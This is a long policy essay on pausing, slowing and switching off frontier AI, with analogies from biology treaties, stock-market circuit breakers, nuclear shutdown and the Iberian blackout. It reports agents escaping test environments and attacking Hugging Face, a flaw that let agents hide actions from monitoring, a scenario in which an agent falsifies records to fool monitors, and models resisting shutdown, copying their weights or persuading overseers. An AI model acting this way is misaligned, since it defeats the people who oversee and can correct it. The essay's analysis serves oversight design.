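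In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, which combined genes from different organisms, because the results might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, they all complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The pause was easier to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of the researchers knew one another and relied on public money. They also gave up very little, since no patient yet took a medicine made this way. Engineered insulin did not reach American pharmacies until 1982. The pause lasted only seven months, and the feared diseases never appeared, so it is weak evidence about a ban that might have to last for decades.

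Few countries relied on biological weapons, but banning them did not stop the Soviet Union from making them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them under the cover of civilian research. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, which killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. Violations were hard to detect because the convention provided for no routine inspections and a vaccine plant looks much like a weapons plant. Soviet leaders also suspected that the Americans were cheating, so they thought it was dangerous to comply.

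The three cases suggest that how much people lose by obeying a ban and how hard it is to detect violations matter separately. Neither the biologists nor the Soviet army stood to lose much by waiting, but only the biologists worked in a community small enough that a violation would probably have come to light. CFCs were expensive to give up until chemists found substitutes, but outsiders could measure the cheating. Violations of a ban on superintelligence would be somewhere in between in how easy they are to detect. Large data centres are easier to find than germs in a vaccine plant, but a new training method can fit in a researcher's notebook.

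The treaty's drafters also cite the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which governments adopted before armies had come to rely on them. It forbids using or transferring such lasers, but not testing them. That may be enough for a weapon that does no harm until a soldier fires it. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, one violation anywhere could be fatal, so a ban would have to work far better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

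### Forbidding is different from withdrawing

Society can carry on as before when a government forbids a technology that nobody yet relies on. Banning superintelligence now, for example, would not force any hospital to close. People would still lose the benefits they had hoped for, which may be great, and someone who dies waiting for a cure loses as much as someone whose treatment stops.

Withdrawing a technology that everyone uses is closer to what the Erewhonians did. It can succeed, as the end of CFCs shows, if people have substitutes and replace the technology one use at a time. For much of the work that AI now does, the only substitute is skilled people, who become scarcer as AI does more of it. A software company whose AI writes nine-tenths of its code changes could still go back to human programmers today, slowly and at some expense, but it may not be able to in ten years.

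A model still in training has no users, but a year later whole companies may rely on it. A ban on the next generation of models would therefore disrupt relatively few users whenever it was introduced, while a ban on all models above a fixed level of ability would disrupt more users with each year of delay. But AI companies have borrowed and spent heavily in the expectation of better models, and if a ban on the next generation ruined some of these companies, their customers could lose the current models too.

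Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once simply running a model could cause a catastrophe, or a model can do much of the work of AI research, limiting training is no longer enough, and governments also have to control how people use existing models. That point may not be far off, given Astra's skill at breaking into computers and how much AI already seems to be speeding up Anthropic's own research. If governments wait until the danger is beyond dispute, they may have to withdraw a technology that they could have prohibited earlier.

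## Can the technology be slowed to a pace that people can govern?

People lose less by slowing a technology than by banning it, because they can keep using it while they learn to correct it. They can limit how fast it operates or how fast new versions replace old ones. Stock exchanges have limited the speed of trading for decades, and in 2026 AI companies began trying to slow the pace of change.

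### Halting a falling market

In October 1987 US share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. According to BloombergQuint's *Do 'Circuit Breakers' Calm Markets or Panic Them?*, a committee led by Nicholas Brady, later Treasury secretary, recommended circuit breakers, which would give traders a "time-out" to assess the situation and attract buyers. Under the current rule, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent.

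The Flash Crash of 2010 did not trip the market-wide breaker, whose thresholds were higher at the time. Most observers thought afterwards that it should have, according to IEX's *price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020). Regulators lowered the thresholds and replaced the Dow Jones index with the broader S&P 500, which made it easier to stop shares and futures together.

They also introduced price bands for individual shares. For most of the day, a large company's shares cannot trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so a share can still lose half its value in a day, but not in a few seconds.

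*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates two ways to handle a price fall that starts with mistaken orders. A price limit moves any sell order below the limit up to the limit, and trading continues. A circuit breaker halts trading by accepting no orders for a fixed time, during which the burst of mistakes may end. A halt should therefore help most when the cause will pass by itself or someone can remove it. It should help less when investors are selling because a pandemic is closing the economy, since they will have the same reason to sell 15 minutes later.

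That was the situation in March 2020, when the market fell by 7 per cent on four days and tripped the breaker each time. The breaker had tripped only once before, in 1997. On three of the four days, according to the New York Stock Exchange, as quoted by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, the market stabilised near the 7 per cent level for most of the remaining session. On 16 March it later fell almost twice as far. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more widely just after trading resumed, but the halts also encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most.

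The prospect of a halt can also provoke selling, because investors try to sell before trading stops. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved by 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. Because the thresholds were only two points apart, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do so quickly. The breaker closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour, and the authorities suspended it.

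The American evidence on the magnet effect is mixed. WFE, the trade association for stock exchanges, found that traders held back just before the four halts of March 2020. The Golub Center found that prices fell faster as they approached the threshold, although circuit breakers tend to trip on days when prices are falling fast. Four halts are too few to settle the question, so the study described by MIT Sloan measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold, using trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Hui Chen, one of the researchers, said that fear of a halt makes some investors sell aggressively, which makes the market more volatile.

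### Taking away the reward for speed

Exchanges can also slow ordinary trading. IEX, a US stock exchange, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. That is too short for a person to do anything useful, but it gives IEX's computers time to detect a price change on another exchange and adjust certain waiting orders before a faster trader exploits the old price.

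*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed a more thorough reform. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. If news raises the value of a share, traders who offered to sell at the old price rush to cancel while others rush to buy from them, and a lead of a millionth of a second can decide who wins. Firms therefore spend heavily on speed. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between Chicago and the New York area that cut the round-trip time for data by three thousandths of a second.

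Budish and his colleagues studied moments when the prices of S&P 500 futures and a fund tracking the same index briefly diverged. The typical opportunity to profit from this lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit on each one hardly changed, so the investment in speed had affected who made the profit without reducing it.

They proposed collecting orders for a short time, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then executing them together at a single price. Suppose one trader is faster than the rest by a time δ, and each batch lasts τ. The extra speed helps only if the news arrives in the last δ of a batch, so the share of the time in which it matters is

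δ / τ

If an exchange collects orders and executes them together every 100 milliseconds, a trader with a lead of 0.1 milliseconds benefits from it only one time in a thousand. Traders who are equally fast have to compete by offering a better price. Few exchanges have adopted batching, and Taiwan's replaced it with continuous trading in 2020. Exchanges earn money from fast connections, and one that switched to batches alone might lose business to the others.

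A market-wide trading halt works because one authority can stop every exchange, anyone can see the index that triggers it, and 15 minutes without trading does little harm. Nobody has comparable authority over AI development worldwide, and companies disagree about what to measure. Only models still in training can be stopped with little harm.

### The calls to pace AI

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. None of the leading companies did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable ones.

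By September 2026 he thought it did make sense. He believed AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The essay, which links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree, with government support, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei hoped these steps would add a year or two before models became critically dangerous, without stopping training altogether.

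### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some work before the essay appeared. The table combines their statements with reports by Axios and Reuters. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, while pretraining is the earlier and more expensive stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

| Company and month in 2026 | What stopped | How long | What prompted it |
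|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning intended for products | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber tests and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Break-ins by its models during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models, and their use with tools | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
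| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date reported | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | No incident; the company raised its safety standard |

OpenAI used the September pause to test its defences. It moved training into offline environments and had its own agents try to break out, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool used in much of the web's software, so the fix also protected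 people outside the company.

But OpenAI itself decided when its defences were good enough. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published a review they had carried out earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

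Anthropic also decides for itself how long the delay lasts. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. If the abilities of AI double every four months, as METR's recent measurements suggest, a six-week delay covers about a third of one doubling period. Smaller research projects are continuing, so the real delay will be somewhat shorter.

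### How much time a waiting period gains

The November announcement came with proposals for a law, including a speed limit on AI that builds better AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

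Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days woefully inadequate. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he should stop the car. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the time Amodei wants to gain. Both figures are upper limits, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

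A slower pace also lets institutions respond later without losing control. In the simple model of delayed control, stretching the doubling time from four months to eight would raise the longest permissible delay from about six months to nearly a year. The EU's AI Act took 39 months, and a delay that long would require a doubling time of at least 27 months, almost seven times the current one. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also describes political institutions as very slow. An agency that could revise its own rules would need less time than a legislature, so a smaller slowdown would be enough.

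### Choosing a trigger

Such an agency would need a counterpart to the S&P 500, a number everyone could use to tell when to slow down. Amodei prefers capability thresholds, above which a company could not train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety, but he has not proposed values for them.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company thinks the best basis for thresholds is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability *pᵢ* at each of *N* places, its perplexity is

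exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5.

Perplexity is much harder to compare than a share index. It depends on which text the testers choose and how the model divides it into words. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories calculate it differently. A company can also make a model much more useful by giving it tools, without improving its predictions. Under OpenAI's proposal, going beyond the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model. But the proposal does not specify what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

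### A worldwide cut in computing power

Regulators could limit computing power, which they can measure before a dangerous model exists. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed a temporary limit in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He would first make people legally liable for harm done by AI. If that proved insufficient, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

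Each industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let it run only if it received a weekly signature from each of three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not keep a favoured country's chips running while stopping the rest. Ordinary consumer computers would be exempt.

Better training methods would gradually offset a cut in computing power. MIRI's treaty assumes that methods improve threefold each year. At that rate, the same computing power would achieve nine times as much after two years, which would almost cancel a 90 per cent cut. After a 99 per cent cut, developers could still achieve less than a tenth of what they could at the start. Methods would probably also improve more slowly under a cut, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

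Chips already in use do not have the secure component. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was growing 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, if every new chip had the component from now on, the old ones would still provide about 19 per cent of the total after two years and 8 per cent after three. A 90 per cent cut would therefore not be possible until the third year, unless owners handed in their old chips.

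Verification would start with a register of chips, which is feasible because very few companies can manufacture the most advanced ones. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips were. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted server within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of it. Detecting a forbidden training run would be harder. Yonadav Shavit suggested in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips could occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would hand over a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to check whether the fingerprints matched.

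Buterin's weekly signatures would avoid much of this inspection because withholding them stops every equipped chip, whatever it is doing. But those chips also run the models that people already use. A cut in computing power large enough to stop the most ambitious training would leave many businesses and hospitals without their AI systems, unless they had a good fallback. A limit on training alone would keep those systems running but require far more inspection.

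### Rivals, delayed benefits and wasted time

If careful companies slow down, careless ones may overtake them. Suppose a leader is L months ahead of a rival and reduces its pace to a fraction *s* of the rival's. The rival catches up after

L / (1 − s) months

Mathur puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. If American companies progressed at half the Chinese rate, they would keep their lead for one to two years. They could probably keep it longer, because followers learn from the leader's models and so would slow down too. American companies are often only a few months apart, so a company that slows down alone can lose its lead much sooner. OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost".

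Companies can avoid this by slowing down together, but that may count as a cartel under competition law. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that new rules would burden young companies and protect Anthropic. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, though he has not said where the boundary lies. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the industry is capturing its regulators, because capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are arguing about AI openly.

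The US government is unlikely to force companies to slow down soon. AP reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, although his administration has agreed with China to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The administration has also signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies that recommends outside evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagrees with Amodei, though his company would sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

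A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and some patients may die waiting for treatments that faster AI would have found. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Even if AI would have prevented all these deaths, which is far more than anyone can expect, a year's delay would be worthwhile, counting only lives lost, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who believed in such medical progress but thought the delay would reduce the chance of extinction by only a tenth of a point could reasonably object.

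Even a well-enforced slowdown achieves little if nobody uses the time. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei would use it to improve day-to-day security, alignment (making models reliably pursue the aims people give them), interpretability and testing. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. OpenAI found and repaired specific faults in 11 days because it could watch its agents break out. Researchers have no equally clear test of whether a model's aims are safe, so a company that pauses to improve alignment will find it much harder to decide when to resume.

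## Would an off switch leave people with the final say?

An off switch, which the press and some bills call a kill switch, differs from a pause in training because it has to stop a model that is already in use, perhaps in thousands of businesses. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who says that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, but that such a switch for AI is more of an aspiration.

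A frontier model instead has many off switches, held by different people. The table lists the main ones. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

| What people stop | Who can stop it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| One task | The user, or the firm that runs the agent | Programs the agent has started elsewhere |
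| An account | The model's provider | Other accounts the agent has opened |
| A model served by one company | That company | Copies on other firms' computers |
| A data centre | Its operator or, with more difficulty, the power company | The same model in other data centres |
| A model with public weights | Each owner of a computer, for that copy only | Everyone else's copies |

A user can stop a task with a click, but that doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent scheduled a program to run at midnight, someone has to find and cancel it before then. A firm can also cancel its agent's passwords and digital keys. The commentator Goryachev points out that if the agent runs on another company's model, the firm can do no more than this, because only the provider can stop the model itself.

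When a provider switches off a model, every customer loses it at once. Shutting down a data centre also interrupts other customers' programs that had no part in the problem. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, and people who downloaded them can run the model without the company's permission or an internet connection.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if the US authorities tried to stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. In its scenario, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed frontier model for hacking and runs it on rented servers. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates new accounts for itself and sends the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer cannot help because it has no control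 over the adapted copy or the servers.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that officials could not lawfully cut the power to an AI agent fast enough. They would first have to find its servers, which could be in many small, inconspicuous places because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. They would probably also need a court order. Even then, the data centre's backup generators, which protect hospitals' data from blackouts, might keep the agent running. Data centres kept running on their own generators in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid.

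Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall that switching off a system at one site is easy, since "you literally unplug a cable". He thinks doing so worldwide would be almost impossible, but that local action could have dealt with the incidents seen so far.

### Switching off Fable 5

The US government made Anthropic switch off two of its models on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government ordered the company by letter to stop foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly tell which customers were foreign.

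According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, new sessions went to the user's default model or to the older Opus 4.8. Sessions in progress ended with an error. Other companies' software lost access to Fable 5, and someone had to connect it to a different model.

The switch worked and customers had a fallback, but this was an easy case. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it. The fallback, Opus 4.8, came from the same company, so it would have been little use if an attacker had taken over Anthropic's servers.

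### Why stopping is a process

Switching off a machine does not always make it safe. In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split more atoms. In an emergency, control rods enter the core and absorb neutrons, which ends the chain reaction within seconds. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and continue to give off heat. If a reactor has run at power P₀ for T seconds, its heat *t* seconds after shutdown is roughly

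P(t) = 0.0622 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

For a reactor that has run for a year, this gives about 6 per cent of full power one second after shutdown, 1 per cent after an hour, 0.4 per cent after a day and 0.2 per cent after a week. Units 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan each produced about 2,400 megawatts of heat at full power. A day after shutdown, each would still have produced more than 10 megawatts, enough to boil away about 15 tonnes of water an hour.

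On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators powered the cooling pumps. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. At unit 2, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam kept working for nearly three days, but eventually all three cores melted. The off switch had worked, but the fuel kept producing heat after shutdown and still needed cooling. Units 5 and 6, already shut down for inspection but still holding hot fuel, avoided a meltdown because one air-cooled generator survived.

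An AI agent can also leave danger behind when it stops. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the accounts it had created would stay open, and another attacker might use them. If the software that runs a power grid stops, someone else has to start matching generation to demand almost immediately. Before using the switch, people need to know what the system will leave unfinished and who will take over.

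### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The four Spanish reactors then operating shut down automatically and diesel generators kept them cool, but restarting the grid was much harder.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened an expert panel to investigate. The panel's factual report of October 2025 describes a cascade in which high voltage caused power stations to disconnect, which raised the voltage further and caused more to disconnect. The final collapse took less than half a minute. As the frequency fell, automatic protection cut off some customers, which helps when a grid has too little power but also tends to raise the voltage. Other protection disconnected the power lines to France, which left Spain and Portugal on their own but kept the failure from spreading through Europe.

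Engineers in Spain took until about 4 a.m. to restore the transmission network, more than 15 hours after it collapsed at 12.33 p.m. Most power stations need electricity to start, so the engineers had to begin with outside help and a few stations capable of a "black start", which means starting without power from the grid. France re-energised a line to Spain at 12.44 p.m. and Morocco did the same at 1.04 p.m., while Spanish hydroelectric stations made black starts. Engineers built up small separate networks, balanced generation and demand in each, and then joined them.

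Portugal had only two stations under contract for black starts. After several failed attempts, one started at 4.11 p.m. Spanish time and the other at 5.26. A connection to Spain at 6.36 sped up the work, and the Portuguese transmission network was complete again shortly after midnight. Portugal later arranged for two more stations to provide black starts.

The grid could recover because engineers could divide it into sections that worked alone. The Conversation, an online magazine, describes this "islanding" as a way to stop failures from spreading through connected systems generally. A hospital could similarly keep an older AI model on its own computers, so it would lose less if a provider stopped its main model, but the provider could not switch off the hospital's copy. As people keep more local copies, stopping the main service does less harm, but it becomes harder to stop every copy of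 a model with a dangerous flaw.

### Practising without the machine

A fallback that relies on people works only if they can still do the job. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the nose until the wings stalled, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

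Since 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration has required airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly slowly by hand, cope without a reliable speed reading, and fly departures and arrivals manually. In 2013 the agency had only encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. A rule is more dependable than encouragement because airlines have reasons to prefer the autopilot on ordinary flights.

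Practice also has to cover the right skills. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well by hand, but had more trouble keeping track of their position without the automatic display and recognising when an instrument had failed. The study was small, but it suggests that engineers who supervise AI would need to practise finding out why a program fails, not just typing code.

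Companies can rehearse shutdowns with real systems too. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program switches off some of the company's own servers at random during working hours. Engineers then have to build services that survive the loss, and they discover weaknesses while they are at their desks. A company that relies on an AI model could run on its backup model for a day each month. The inconvenience would be worth it if the company discovered that the backup no longer worked.

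### The bills and orders of 2026

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's part in the attack on Hugging Face became public. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

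According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if their operators sell access and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Depending on the danger, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to restrict access, reduce computing power, disable one ability or shut the system down. The government would have no switch of its own, and the company would have to carry out the order. The bill could also require companies to move customers to a backup or an earlier model. Companies that disobeyed an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

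A model still in testing earns nothing and has no outside customers, so it might fall outside these definitions. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test. In any case, an emergency order could not have helped before 20 July, because nobody had identified the agents as OpenAI's until then. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a power quickly against an intrusion. He also fears that companies would do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

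The bill was still in committee in mid-September, and none of the American shutdown proposals had become law by 23 November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the term ends on 3 January 2027.

California has gone further in planning, but not yet in law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down certain powerful models. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state officials and outside experts to study the idea. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains that the order did not require any company to install a switch. The experts' recommendations appeared two months later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists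 an emergency power for the state to order an immediate shutdown.

Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the state would step in only if the danger was imminent and the developer could not or would not contain it. Each company would also need a tested shutdown plan. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to look for ways the plan could fail, including a model resisting shutdown, a model copying its weights elsewhere and outsiders gaining access to the shutdown controls. Requiring a tested plan is better than only requiring a switch, because a company with an untested switch might discover in an emergency that it doesn't work. But Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the recommendations acknowledge that models already running on independent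 servers are hard to disable.

CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that at the start of December Newsom was planning another order so that state agencies could prepare for laws the legislature had not yet passed. The legislature meets briefly on 7 December and not again until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Becerra has promised "real shutdown authority". Wiblin says an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028 unless two-thirds of both houses voted to bring it into force immediately.

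The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The remark in the title, which continues "created in the US", is a fair point about a switch that Britain would hold alone, since Britain cannot order an American data centre to stop. But Britain could still use its own switch on systems running in Britain. And when Anthropic disabled Fable 5, British customers lost it because of a decision in Washington. A country that relies on foreign models can therefore lose ones it wants to keep using because of another government's decision, while being unable to shut down models abroad that it thinks are dangerous.

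Since August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. This power applies to the European market and does not oblige a company to delete a model elsewhere.

### False alarms and stolen switches

A good fallback would save the delivery company 700 each time it had to stop its routing software. If the fallback cost 20 a year, it would pay for itself only if the company had to stop the software at least once every 35 years. A firm may reasonably decline to pay for protection against a rarer stoppage, but other people bear much of the loss.

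A switch also gives attackers a new target. On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of the computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and restored power within hours by closing the breakers by hand, because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. Someone who seized the shutdown controls of a widely used AI model could cause a similar interruption, and its customers might have no manual way to carry on.

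Any given alarm is likely to be false because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a model once a day, and the model is dangerously out of control on one day in a thousand. The monitor detects this 99 per cent of the time, but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other days. In a thousand days, people can expect about one true alarm and ten false ones. If they shut down the model at every alarm, about 91 per cent of the shutdowns will be unnecessary, and they may start to ignore the monitor.

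Requiring two independent monitors to agree would reduce false alarms to about one in ten thousand days. About 91 per cent of alarms would then be true, but the pair would miss 2 per cent of emergencies instead of 1. Many nuclear plants use four separate instruments for an important measurement and shut down the reactor if any two signal a problem. These figures hold only if the monitors fail for different reasons. Two monitors that read the same falsified records, for instance, would both miss the agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario.

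### Persuading the people at the switch

According to Business Today, Geoffrey Hinton thinks kill switches will not work in the long run because a superintelligent system could persuade the people in charge not to use them. Leaving aside whether a machine would want to avoid being switched off, this objection applies even to a switch that works perfectly. The system might not have to lie to persuade them. If hospitals would lose power without it, it would only have to point this out.

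An off switch gives people more control if any one of several people can use it than if all of them must agree. Suppose five people are in charge of the switch, and the system has an even chance of persuading each of them, independently, not to use it. If all five must agree to a shutdown, the system stays on 97 per cent of the time, because it needs to persuade only one of them. That falls to 3 per cent if any one of them can shut it down, because the system then has to persuade all five. A similar rule applies on aircraft carriers, where a junior sailor can stop a landing. This arrangement causes more false alarms, because any of the five may panic. It would also protect people less than the 3 per cent figure suggests, because an argument good enough to convince one person may well convince the others.

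Nitzberg suggests that each chip in a data centre should run only if it receives a message from the authorities every minute, so people could stop the system by doing nothing. This is a more frequent version of Buterin's weekly signatures. It would help when officials were slow or couldn't agree, but the system could still persuade them to keep sending the messages. An attacker who blocked the messages could also shut down every chip at once.

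People could also write down in advance what will trigger a shutdown, so that nobody has to debate it with the system during an emergency. Axios reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation would avoid both persuasion and delay, but it would hand the decision to another machine, which the AI system might deceive. Hinton's argument still holds for a system far cleverer than everyone who designed these measures, but they make the switch more useful against the less capable systems that people will have to stop first.

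### Who should decide?

The American proposals leave the first response to the company, because it can see what its model is doing and act within minutes. But Vermeer notes that a company has little incentive to use an off switch, because stopping costs it money and helps its competitors. An outside authority therefore needs the power to act when the company does not. Under California's plan, a shutdown order would stay in force while the company challenged it in court, so that a dangerous system could not keep running for several more weeks.

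According to Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the process to be transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It complained that the June order met none of these conditions. The government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said a demonstration had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders could not judge the dispute without seeing the government's evidence.

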